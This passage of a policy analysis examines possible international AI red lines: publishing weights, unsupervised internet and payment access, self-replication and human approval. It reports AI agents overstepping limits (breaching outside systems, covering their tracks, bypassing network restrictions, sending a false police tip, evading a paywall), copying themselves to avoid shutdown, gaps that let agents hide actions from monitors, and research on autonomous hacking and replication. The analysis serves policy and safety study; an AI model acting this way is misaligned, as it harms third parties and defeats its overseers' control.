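These cut-offs have familiar weaknesses. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have crossed the compute threshold by 20 October, while four had crossed the size threshold. A developer could keep its next model just under two trillion parameters, and the organisations that rank models often disagree. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, so companies have an incentive to publish before the rules become final. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December.

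Chinese developers can still release models openly, but under government supervision. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and the Chinese developer MiniMax had completed the new registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas by 22 October. The commerce ministry said it feared that malicious groups would use AI to attack critical infrastructure, a reason for supervision that would be familiar in Washington. The two governments might be able to agree to keep hacking tools away from criminals, even if neither would give up open models in general.

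### What outsiders can see

When a developer publishes weights under its own name, there is very little room to dispute that the release happened or who made it. Every government can download the file, see who posted it and when, and start testing it the same day. Under the earlier formula for detection, discovery is close to certain.

By the time a violation is discovered, it is too late to stop copies of the model from spreading. The violator gains customers and influence but not much of a lead over its rival, which can download the model too, while the danger from misuse falls on everyone. A ban on publishing weights would therefore do little to slow a race between two states that can both train strong models, but it might do more to keep those models from criminals who can't train their own.

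Private transfers are much harder to observe. At one byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes and would fit on a portable hard drive. Sending it to an ally's data centre over a connection of ten gigabits per second would take less than half an hour. To an outside observer, the transfer would look like any other encrypted traffic between data centres. China's registration system would record a licensed transfer, but the record would belong to the Chinese government, the party a rival would want to check.

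A staged leak is visible, but whoever arranged it can deny responsibility because the weights don't show who put them online. When LLaMA leaked, researchers outside Meta had legitimate copies, so the company was far from the only possible source. A state that wanted to break a ban on publication could tell a company to give copies to a few dozen partners and wait for one of them to leak the weights.

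Switzerland's proposal on anti-satellite weapons suggests judging states by the result, whatever the explanation. Each state would be responsible if the weights of a model trained on its territory became public. States could no longer use a leak as an excuse, and governments would have a strong reason to make their companies guard their models. But the rule would also punish victims of theft, and a hostile state could steal a rival's model and publish it to make the rival look guilty. Negotiators could allow for an occasional accident, as the superpowers did with slight breaches of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, but a single leak of a dangerous model would be enough to do the damage.

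## Giving AI systems unsupervised access to the internet or to money

A developer that keeps a model's weights private still has to decide which outside tools and services to connect the model to. A rule against "unsupervised internet access" would forbid some of these connections, but which ones depends on how it defines access and supervision.

### Five kinds of access and three kinds of supervision

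Suppose a museum uses an AI agent to arrange loans of paintings. The staff could let it do any of the following:

- Read web pages, such as shipping companies' price lists.
- Send data, for example by filling in a booking form or writing to another museum.
- Run code on machines outside the museum, such as a rented server.
- Hold credentials, meaning passwords or digital keys that let it act in the museum's name.
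- Spend the museum's money.

Access to the internet and access to money overlap somewhat, since a password may open a bank account. Even reading a page sends a request to somebody else's computer, and going from reading to sending can take a single click. When Anthropic reviewed its own tests in the autumn of 2026, it found that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted an online form despite instructions to stop just before doing so, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

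The staff could supervise the agent by approving each action beforehand, by watching live with the power to stop it, or by reading its logs later. That makes fifteen combinations, and the table shows roughly what could go wrong in each before anyone stepped in.

| The agent can | Staff approve each action | Staff watch live | Staff read the logs later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read pages | Very little | A few unwanted visits | Many unwanted visits |
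| Send data | A bad message that looked fine | One or two bad messages | Any number of bad messages |
| Run code on outside machines | A harmful program that looked harmless | The start of an attack | A whole attack |
| Hold credentials | A misuse that looked routine | The first obvious misuse | Days of acting in the museum's name |
| Spend money | A fraud that also fooled the staff | A few payments | The loss of the whole balance |

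Suppose negotiators agree that danger increases down the table and to the right, and that they will never permit a cell while forbidding one above it or to its left. They would still have 54 lines to choose from, not counting the rules that permit or forbid everything. They would probably also disagree about the order, since a password to a hospital's records may be more dangerous than a $50 gift card.

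A rule that forbade only the bottom right cell, which is the easiest to describe and probably alarms people most, would still let an agent with the museum's passwords work all night with nobody watching. The rule closest to "no gas" would forbid every cell in the table, so the system would have no live connection. The next simplest rule would require a person to approve every action, whatever the system's access.

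Official language is usually much looser. In a joint statement in September 2026, world leaders insisted that AI remain under "human direction, oversight and control", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. If an agent runs unattended over a weekend and someone reads its logs on Monday, it is arguably under oversight, but it is hard to say that anyone controlled it while it ran.

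### From a warning to a product feature

Keeping AI systems off the internet was once a simple rule, at least as advice. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, described this advice on Lex Fridman's podcast on 13 April 2023, in the episode *The Case for Halting AI Development*. He said safety researchers had warned for years that teaching an AI system to write code and connecting it to the internet were among the most dangerous things people could do with it.

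Twelve days later, Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, turned the advice into a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI. It began with four rules: don't teach it to code, don't connect it to the internet, don't give it a public API and don't start an arms race. He based the second rule on the view that a system should learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and nothing about manipulating them or gaining power. He wrote that the industry had broken all four rules.

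Tegmark called the list "conventional past wisdom", but there is little sign that the leading companies had ever followed it. In 2021 OpenAI trained a research model called WebGPT to search the web and follow links.

By the time he was writing, browsing was already part of ordinary products. Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine that February. In May, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #12* went through a list of things that Google's chatbot Bard could supposedly do and ChatGPT could not, including searching the internet, voice input and exporting text to Gmail. Mowshowitz pointed out that ChatGPT could already search, through its browsing mode or Bing, and nobody in that comparison treated internet access as a boundary.

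Two years later OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini, which could search the web, run code and analyse files within a single task, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini AI models that think with images*. The test results on OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, had headings for coding and "agentic tool use". By 2026 OpenAI had agents such as Dots, which browse and operate apps for customers.

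Users make these connections too, not only developers. Tegmark mentioned that people had already told GPT-4 to work on self-improving AI, and even on destroying humanity. Anyone who can use a model through an API can connect it to the internet with fairly simple software. A general ban on such connections would therefore have to cover millions of customers as well as a handful of companies, and the developer of an open model couldn't cut off a customer who broke the ban.

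A rival learns nothing new when one more AI agent browses the internet unsupervised, as one would expect from Manheim's complaint about red lines. Only a kind of access that is still unusual could serve as a bright line.

### Bank accounts and wallets

Spending money is a plausible candidate for a bright line, because payments by agents are newer and companies are still working out the rules. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, with Mastercard, American Express and PayPal among its partners. The protocol uses digitally signed records, called mandates, of what a customer has allowed. A customer who is present signs a mandate for specific items at a specific price. A customer who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for under $200, and the agent buys whatever meets them.

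The second arrangement doesn't fit well in any column of the museum table, because the customer approved something in advance but never saw the purchase. The protocol also gives the card network and the customer's bank a record that an agent took part and whether a person was present. If schemes like this become standard, supervision of payments will leave a record, which supervision of browsing generally does not. But the payment companies will hold that record, and it will be only as reliable as the software that creates it.

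Cryptocurrency payments involve fewer checks. In May 2025 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced a payment method, x402. A program requests something from a website, such as a dataset, and the site replies with a price. The program signs a payment from its wallet, and the site delivers the data once it has checked the payment. The buyer needs no account with the seller, and no person has to take part.

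A wallet is essentially a secret key that lets its holder move funds recorded on a public ledger. Some companies hold keys for their customers and check who they are, much as a bank does. If the user keeps the key, the differences are large:

| | Bank account | Wallet whose user keeps the key |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open one? | A person or company that the bank has identified | Anyone, including a program, that can generate a key |
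| Who can see the payments? | The bank, and authorities with the legal power to ask | Anyone who looks at the ledger |
| Who knows the owner? | The bank | Possibly only the owner |
| Who can stop a payment? | The bank | Usually nobody, though issuers of some dollar-backed coins can freeze them |

An American bank knows who owns an account, but it won't routinely show the payments to a rival government such as China's. Beijing can see every payment from a cryptocurrency wallet on the public ledger, but not whether the wallet belongs to an AI company, a criminal or a private individual. The owner's name may come out when somebody converts the cryptocurrency to ordinary money at a regulated exchange, but an agent can avoid this step by paying sellers directly in cryptocurrency.

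Governments could require every account that an agent can spend from to have an identified human or corporate owner. This rule would be fairly clear, and banks already do most of the identity checks it would require. It would help police find someone responsible after a fraud. It would be much less useful between rival states, because each would depend on the other's banks to identify account owners, and a program can create a new cryptocurrency wallet in less than a second.

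Money is easier to limit than internet access because it comes in amounts. An agent with $50 in a prepaid account can't lose more than that, but it is very hard to cap the harm an agent could do with a web connection. A spending cap is therefore a good safeguard within a company. It works less well as a line between rivals, because any particular amount is arbitrary and either side can argue for a slightly higher one.

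There is little evidence so far about what happens when agents misuse money. The nearest case in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, is that Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Avoiding the payment was bad behaviour, but it is weak evidence of what Claude would do with a bank account.

### Access that nobody granted

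"Granting" access implies that somebody decided to give it. In the most serious incidents of 2026, nobody seems to have done so.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had breached three companies' systems during tests. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reported that a configuration error had given the model internet access. According to Anadolu Agency, the misconfigured tests went back to April.

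OpenAI's agents gained access that the company had meant to deny them. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They left notes for one another and tried to cover their tracks, CNA reports. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the agent responsible had spent four and a half days trying to complete its task. If so, a person watching live would have had plenty of time to intervene. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that the agents were probably its own.

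The delay was longer in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has apologised for models' access to Australian government sites and admitted that the company responded badly, according to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*.

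On 18 July, Claude also sent a police force a tip containing invented information. The form's spam filter caught the tip, so it went no further. The incident came to light on 28 September, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

The last incident in the table below is the one that led OpenAI to pause much of its research in September.

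| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude breaches three companies | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | June | August | September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July |
| Claude sends false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | By 11 October |
| OpenAI agent contacts outside chatbot | 20 September | Within about 20 minutes | Within a week |

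A ban on granting access would not have covered the breaches of Hugging Face and the three companies, because nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had chosen to connect those systems. It would apply most clearly to the tests in Anthropic's October report, where staff had let Claude use the live web. But Anthropic considers those cases much less severe than the earlier breaches, so the ban wouldn't be very useful.

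Negotiators could instead base the rule on the result, as Switzerland suggested for anti-satellite weapons. A developer would be in breach if its model reached the live internet without approval, whatever the reason. This would cover configuration errors and escapes, but an honest company could break the rule without knowing it, as it could with a capability threshold.

A duty to report would deal with part of that problem. OpenAI could hardly have told Australia about the portal in July, when it didn't know, but it could have done so in August. A rule requiring developers to notify the victim within a few days of discovery would at least punish something they could control. But it would also discourage them from looking closely for incidents, unless it required them to review their logs too.

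When an attack involves two states, even a short delay in identifying its source could be dangerous. OpenAI did not identify the agents as its own until four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Both are private companies, and the matter ended in apologies and technical reports. If hundreds of agents had attacked a Chinese government network instead, Chinese officials might have had to decide how to respond before anyone in California knew that an American company was involved.

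### A line that OpenAI drew for itself

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI drew a line based on what a model run could access, regardless of whether the run had misbehaved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

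OpenAI also admitted that it had not been monitoring every training run that used tools. It extended its monitoring, which it estimated would need about 20% as much computing as the monitored models used. Staff were supposed to pause the activity if the system reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

That arrangement was soon tested. On 20 September, an agent in training got past its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring flagged this within about 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» توقف تدريب أقوى نماذجها بعد اختراقه لحدوده* (2026). The run then continued for about two and a half hours. It failed to stop automatically as it should have, and the staff were confused about whether to stop it themselves,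 according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the 30-minute rule applied, the staff took about five times as long as it allowed to stop the run.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model after training. Readers disagreed about what "with tool-use" applied to. Business Standard thought it applied only to inference, so all training stopped. Al Bayan thought it also applied to training and evaluation, in which case training without tools could have continued.

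"Defined broadly" is sensible in an instruction inside one company. Employees who aren't sure whether something is a tool can ask, and the broad wording encourages them to stop when in doubt. A rival government has no such option, and it would have no reason to accept OpenAI's answer. "Most capable models" has the same weakness, and it also makes a rule about an act depend on capability.

The pause also had to allow some of the activity it restricted. Business Standard reports that OpenAI would end it only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses). The company used its strongest models for this work, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found new flaws, which engineers could then fix. An outsider who could see only that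 OpenAI's servers were busy could not have told this work apart from the paused training.

Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that this was 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September, the day of the incident. The wider pause was probably shorter, because OpenAI decided on it some time after the incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the resumption on 23 October, 22 days later, a delay about twice as long as the pause itself.

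Under the new restriction that replaced it, OpenAI trains its most advanced models with "no internet access", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The models practise browsing on a stored copy of the web instead. The restriction lasts until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", though Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't describe those safeguards.

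Anthropic had announced a similar change two weeks earlier. The Tribune reports that the company cut live internet access from its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, and that it moved some public tests offline or dropped them.

This is some of the better evidence that access could provide a focal point. Two competitors, each worried about its own models, chose no live access as the limit, although they applied it to different parts of their work. Neither tried to define a safe amount of browsing. The case only roughly resembles Schelling's matching game, because each company could read about the other's incidents and both faced pressure from the same press and government. But a negotiator looking for a limit on access would do better to start with no live access than with any of the 54 lines through the museum table.

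The limit is also fairly easy to keep. A stored copy of the web meets most training needs, and Engadget reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", though some evaluations may still need it. Rivals are more likely to keep a limit that demands little of them, but their keeping it is also weaker evidence that they would accept a limit that set them back.

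Neither company's restriction covers products, so a model can train on a stored copy of the web and then browse the live web as soon as customers start using it. OpenAI defends this difference on the grounds that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. That is a reasonable distinction for preventing accidents, but it would do little to reassure a government worried about what the finished model can do.

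### What an outsider could check

A website's operator may work out that a visitor is a program, but usually can't tell whether a person approved the visit. If an agent does damage, as at Hugging Face, the victim may notice before the developer does. Harmless visits are much less likely to attract attention, so an outsider would learn about a small, biased sample of the times the line was crossed. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times, and it's hard to know how many of them would otherwise have found out.

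The evidence that an AI system is supervised stays inside the company, and even people with unusual access may struggle to confirm it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two organisations had not verified this.

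Checking that an AI system has no internet connection should be easier than checking that it is supervised, since an inspector could look for cables and wireless equipment. However, when OpenAI reduced its training systems' outside connections after the Hugging Face attack, it kept some for measurements, logging and authentication. Its red-teaming agents then gained limited forms of internet access through flaws in almost every one of these services, according to Business Standard. A company could therefore sincerely but wrongly report that its models had no internet access.

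A physical gap, with no connection of any kind between the training computers and the outside world, would be a clearer limit. Two governments could describe it in the same words, and inspectors could check it during a visit. It would be expensive, because engineers would have to work on site and a company couldn't use the same machines to serve customers. Someone could also restore the connection after the inspectors left. Continuous on-site monitoring would help with that, but it would bring inspectors much closer to the company's secrets.

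Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving independent evaluators employee-like access to check whether AI companies follow their own safety practices. They could look at approval settings and logs, which is most of what they would need to check compliance with a rule on supervision. Beijing would have little reason to rely on an evaluator chosen by Anthropic, but the United States would probably not let Beijing choose one with that access.

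## Autonomous self-replication

An inspector who reads a company's approval logs or checks its network cables assumes that the AI system is still on the company's computers. If the system has started a working copy of itself somewhere else, that copy will keep running even if the company switches off every machine it owns. This is the main reason so many proposed red lines cover self-replication.

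Copies that replicate themselves are also hard to eliminate. Suppose 1,000 copies are running, each starts another one every week, and a coordinated search removes 90% of them. The remaining 100 would grow to 1,600 within four weeks. To make the number fall, searchers would have to remove more than half of the copies every week, in every country where they are running.

An AI model is harder to spread secretly than a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. A worm may take up a few kilobytes and run on almost any computer. A language model usually takes up many gigabytes, and a strong one needs expensive chips that somebody owns and pays to run.

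### Four events called replication

People use "self-replication" for at least four different events:

| Event | Example | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying files on one machine | A program makes a nightly backup of the model | Nobody needs to, because nothing new is running |
| Starting a working copy | A second copy starts on the company's servers when demand rises | The company |
| Obtaining outside computing resources | The system rents a stranger's server, or breaks into it, and runs a copy there | The server's owner, once somebody tells him |
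| Persisting without human support | The copy pays its own bills and replaces copies that people delete | Perhaps nobody, while some copies stay hidden |

Researchers define self-replication differently. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) counts a system as having replicated once it has started a separate working copy with the same functions. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for self-replication, also requires that the system can persist and work in different computing environments, and it grades replication and persistence on separate scales.

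A rule against copying files would forbid backups, and a rule against starting working copies would forbid something any company with a popular chatbot does routinely. Persistence is the event people fear most, but a rule against it would take effect very late, and negotiators would have to agree on how long a copy must last to count as persisting. The best event to prohibit is probably running a copy on outside computing resources, because from then on stopping the system depends on someone who may not know it is there. Companies rent outside servers all the time, so the rule would also have to specify who may decide to use them.

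### The Fudan experiments

Pan and his colleagues, computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai, published their first study in December 2024. OpenAI and Google had tested their own models on replication tasks and reported little risk. The Fudan researchers tested two weaker models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, because anyone can run these on their own machines. They connected each model to software that let it type commands on a computer, and told it ten times to replicate itself on the local device.

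The Qwen system succeeded in nine trials and the Llama system in five, and neither refused in any trial. In one failed trial, a system shut down the process running its own model because it had identified that process as a possible obstacle to the copy. The researchers had first seen a system copy itself between two machines on a local network, but for safety they ran the counted trials on a single isolated machine.

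Their second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 systems, again with ten trials each. This time a system had to log in to a second container (a walled-off software environment that behaves much like a separate computer), move its files there and get them running. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the best two succeeded in 70% of trials. One of the eleven used a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a personal computer. Ten trials are too few to show that the other 21 systems lacked the ability, because a system that succeeds one time in five on average will fail all ten trials about 11% of the time.

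*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a forum post, had already called the first study's task "rather trivial", because the systems mostly copied files, ran them and checked for errors. The second study's task was harder, and the researchers deliberately left some of the required software off the list they supplied. But both containers were on the same physical server, the instruction included the login details, and nobody was defending the target.

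The second study also found that success rose with general ability (a correlation of 0.69 with scores on a broad benchmark) and especially with skill in language and coding. This is a problem for any rule that forbids the ability to replicate. According to the forum post, someone can tell an agent to copy a folder to another machine and run a program in it, without mentioning replication. A model that couldn't follow that instruction would be useless for much ordinary computer work.

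### From component tasks to hacked machines

RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from Britain's AISI, splits replication into separate skills: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate under 5% across 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60%. They were best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. AISI judged them unlikely to replicate in the real world. The British government also said, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture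 yet*, that the results were not an assessment of real-world risk.

A system can score high on separate tasks and still be unlikely to complete all of them. If it succeeded 60% of the time at each of four stages and had only one try at each, it would complete the sequence about 13% of the time. A system that could keep trying would do better, but each failed attempt would give someone a chance to notice it.

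AISI's finding about copying onto new machines is now partly out of date. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported tests at Palisade Research, a security research group. An agent had to break into another computer over a network, then start a working model there along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. The researchers did not tell the agent what weaknesses the target had.

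| Model in control | Weights that it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Its own | 33% |

Claude and GPT can't reach their own weights, so for them the test measured whether they could install a different model on a hacked machine. Qwen did copy itself, and a successful copy could then attack the next machine. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so 81% is probably no longer the best a model could do on this test.

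The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* adds that the targets were poorly defended and that the researchers told the agents which machines to attack. Palisade also built a simulator in which one model's copies reached 13,000 within twelve hours, doubling roughly every 53 minutes if they started from one. But the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of weak targets, and Palisade presents the figure as an upper limit. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents to automate familiar attacks than about an AI system getting out of control.

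None of these success rates measures how long a copy would last once people started looking for it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly start small deployments without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. Starting a copy has become much easier, but keeping it running still seems to be the main obstacle.

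### Whether anyone has crossed the line

Pan and colleagues announced in the title of their first paper that AI systems had crossed the line. After the Palisade tests, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) quoted the researchers as saying that autonomous self-replication was "no longer hypothetical". In response to the Fudan claim, the forum post said that METR's standard for autonomous replication also required a system to earn money and spend it on computing power, which the Fudan systems had not done.

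Much of this dispute is about which rule people have in mind. The Beijing scientists' wording forbids systems that are "able" to copy themselves without approval, and the Fudan systems had arguably crossed that line in 2024, if a test in an easy setting counts. They had not broken a rule against unapproved copying, because the researchers gave explicit approval with the instruction "Replicate yourself". Such an experiment can show that a system is able to copy itself, but not that it would do so without permission.

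A few tests come closer to that. In one scenario from the second Fudan study, a system working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down, and in some cases it copied itself without an instruction to do so. This is worrying, though the researchers had built the scenario to see whether it would happen. (The first study also had a test of shutdown avoidance, but there the researchers added code that told the system to replicate when a shutdown signal arrived. They name the signal as SIGKILL, which a Linux program cannot catch, so they presumably used a gentler one.)

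AISI still found that there was "not yet evidence" of models attempting to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The two findings are compatible if "spontaneously" excludes scenarios that researchers design to provoke the behaviour. The hacking incidents of 2026 were not designed to provoke self-replication, but accounts of the attack on Hugging Face describe OpenAI's agents breaking into outside systems, not copying their own weights to them.

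### "Without explicit human authorisation"

Ordinary software routinely starts copies of AI models. A company with a popular chatbot runs the same model on many machines, and a program such as Kubernetes starts more copies when demand rises and stops them when it falls. No person approves each copy; the program follows settings that an engineer wrote, perhaps a year earlier. The result is technically much like a successful Fudan trial, so only the phrase "without explicit human authorisation" distinguishes this everyday event from a forbidden one.

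Two research projects have tested agents in exactly this setting. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which an agent does ordinary work on a Kubernetes system. Its instructions never mention copying, and the test is whether it starts copies when the service becomes overloaded. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) uses a similar set-up, giving agents manuals, logs, access to computing resources, and jobs such as balancing the load between machines.

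The first of these projects treats the agent's own decision to replicate as the source of the risk. That decision is reasonable to study, but it doesn't settle whether the copying is unauthorised. An engineer who told an agent to keep a service running, and gave it the means to start more machines, could fairly say he had approved whatever copies it needed. Nobody would have minded if a human administrator had made the same decision.

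The phrase gets harder to apply as the permission gets broader:

| What the person approved | What the system did | Did a human explicitly authorise the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| This copy, on this machine | Started it | Yes |
| Up to 50 copies on the company's servers when demand is high | Started the 37th at 3 a.m. | Yes, if a standing permission counts |
| "Do whatever it takes to keep the site up" | Rented a server abroad and put a copy on it | Arguably not |
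| One agent, which may use helpers | Started ten helpers, each of which started ten more | Perhaps for the first ten |
| An AI system that reviews requests for more copies | Approved another system's request | Only by way of a machine |

Requiring a person to approve every copy would forbid the way companies run their services now. But if any human instruction counts as approval, a careless manager could authorise nearly anything by saying "whatever it takes". A sensible compromise would require each permission to specify the machines, the maximum number of copies and an expiry date. Negotiators could agree on those three requirements fairly easily, though the numbers would be arbitrary, as they are for any spending cap.

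Helper agents are often less alarming than the word "copy" suggests. When an agent built on a hosted model starts another agent, both usually depend on the same developer's servers, and the developer can cut them both off. Pan and colleagues used models they could run locally because an agent that depended on OpenAI's server would stop working, along with any supposed replica, if OpenAI switched the server off.

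So the rule is better based on where the model's weights are running than on how many agents exist. One possible wording is that an AI system may start a working copy of a model only on machines that an identified person has assigned to it beforehand. This would allow Kubernetes and most helper agents but prohibit copies on hacked machines and the server rented abroad. A company could still undermine the rule by assigning its system every cloud service in the world, so assignments would need to be limited to machines that the company could shut down itself. Outsiders would have difficulty checking either the list of assigned machines or the shutdown arrangements.

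### Finding out about a copy

A government knows when it has tested a nuclear weapon, but if an AI system copies itself, the government that signed the agreement may learn of it from a stranger who has found the copy, or may never learn of it.

Finding a working copy of a closed model on a stranger's server is strong evidence that something went wrong, because none should be there. The developer could recognise its own weights but, as with a leak, couldn't tell from them who or what had put them there. Investigators would learn even less from finding an open model such as Qwen, because anyone may download and run it. They would have to work out from the machine's records whether a person had started the copy, and the intruder may have deleted those records.

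The owner of a hacked machine may notice, because running a model keeps expensive chips busy and copying one moves a lot of data. If the system instead rents a server with money it controls, it looks to the cloud provider like any other paying customer.

Establishing what happened would probably also require the developer's cooperation, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face. At OpenAI's invitation, METR (2026) sent investigators to its offices on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack began. They worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied. They had planned to stay for two days but returned twice in August, the second time because OpenAI offered fuller records after they pointed out gaps. A rival government investigating a copy in its own networks could not count on this kind of cooperation from the developer.

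Intent is even harder to establish. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student at Cornell, released a worm from MIT to hide where it came from. It spread much more aggressively than he had meant it to and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers without authorisation, but not that he meant to do any damage. Two rival states have no court that could compel evidence from both of them. A government could deliberately plant an agent in its rival's networks and call it an accident, and the rival could not tell from that claim alone whether it was true.

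### What a state could promise

A promise that no system will replicate is really a promise about what people will do before and after it happens.

Before any self-replication happens, a government could forbid companies to give an AI system access to both its own weights and the means to run them elsewhere. The engineer in the earlier invented case broke this rule in March, and the evidence of compliance would again be in the company's own records. The rule would also be hard to apply to open models. In Palisade's tests, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model ran on a single chip, and no government can inspect everyone who owns such a chip. A state could realistically promise to supervise its large developers and prosecute reckless users, but not to prevent every escape.

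A duty to notify has a precedent in nuclear accidents. In April 1986 workers at a Swedish power plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the disaster. Five months later governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. An equivalent duty for AI could take effect as soon as a developer suspected that a copy was running outside its control, without requiring the developer to admit fault. Notification would have to be quick, because in Palisade's tests Qwen took about 50 minutes to make a successful hop to a new machine. At that rate, and with enough vulnerable machines, a model could make more than a hundred successive hops in the four days that OpenAI needed to recognise its own agents after Hugging Face's disclosure.

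Even prompt notification would not remove a copy from a foreign server. In one of Palisade's runs, Qwen moved from the United States to Canada, Finland and India and left a working copy in each. At 50 minutes per move, that takes about two and a half hours, while a request for legal help from another country usually takes far longer. States could agree in advance on whom to call, how quickly to switch off a suspect server and which records to preserve for investigators. The developer's government could supply a digital fingerprint of the model file, which would help cloud companies search for exact copies without revealing the weights. The fingerprint would no longer match if the file were changed even slightly.

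Help with containment is probably the most promising of these duties between rivals. A state usually gains nothing from leaving someone else's escaped AI system running in its data centres, and outsiders can check whether the state responded to a request for help much more easily than whether it caused an escape. But a false request could shut down a competitor's legitimate business, so the state receiving it would want evidence first, and collecting it gives the escaped system more time to spread.

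## Removing humans from a decision loop

Many of the rules considered so far depend on a person approving something, such as a payment, a new server or a working copy of a model. A rule against removing humans from a decision makes that approval itself the bright line. Governments have discussed such a rule mainly for weapons, and the United States and China have agreed on a version for nuclear weapons. Campaigners now want a similar rule for AI research.

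### Approving, vetoing and being absent

Military writers describe a person as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". The roles differ in what happens if the person does nothing:

- An approver has to say yes before the system acts. If she does nothing, the system does nothing either.
- A person with a veto can stop an action that the system has chosen. If he does nothing, the system goes ahead.
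- An absent person can neither approve the action nor stop it. Someone switched the system on, perhaps hours earlier, but nobody can affect what it does next.

The difference between requiring an operator's approval and giving him a veto matters most when communications fail. Suppose an enemy jams the radio link to an armed drone that has just found a target. If the drone needs approval, it has to hold its fire. If the operator has only a veto, the drone attacks and he can't stop it. Jamming therefore removes the operator's veto without anyone changing a setting. It also gives armies a strong reason not to require approval, because a drone that needs it can't attack wherever the enemy can jam the link.

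A person can also approve one decision and have no part in the next. A soldier who lays a mine chooses where it goes but has no say in who steps on it. An officer who sends a drone to destroy any tank in a certain valley has approved the mission but not the specific target. Negotiators would have to specify whether a human must approve the mission, the target or the moment of firing.
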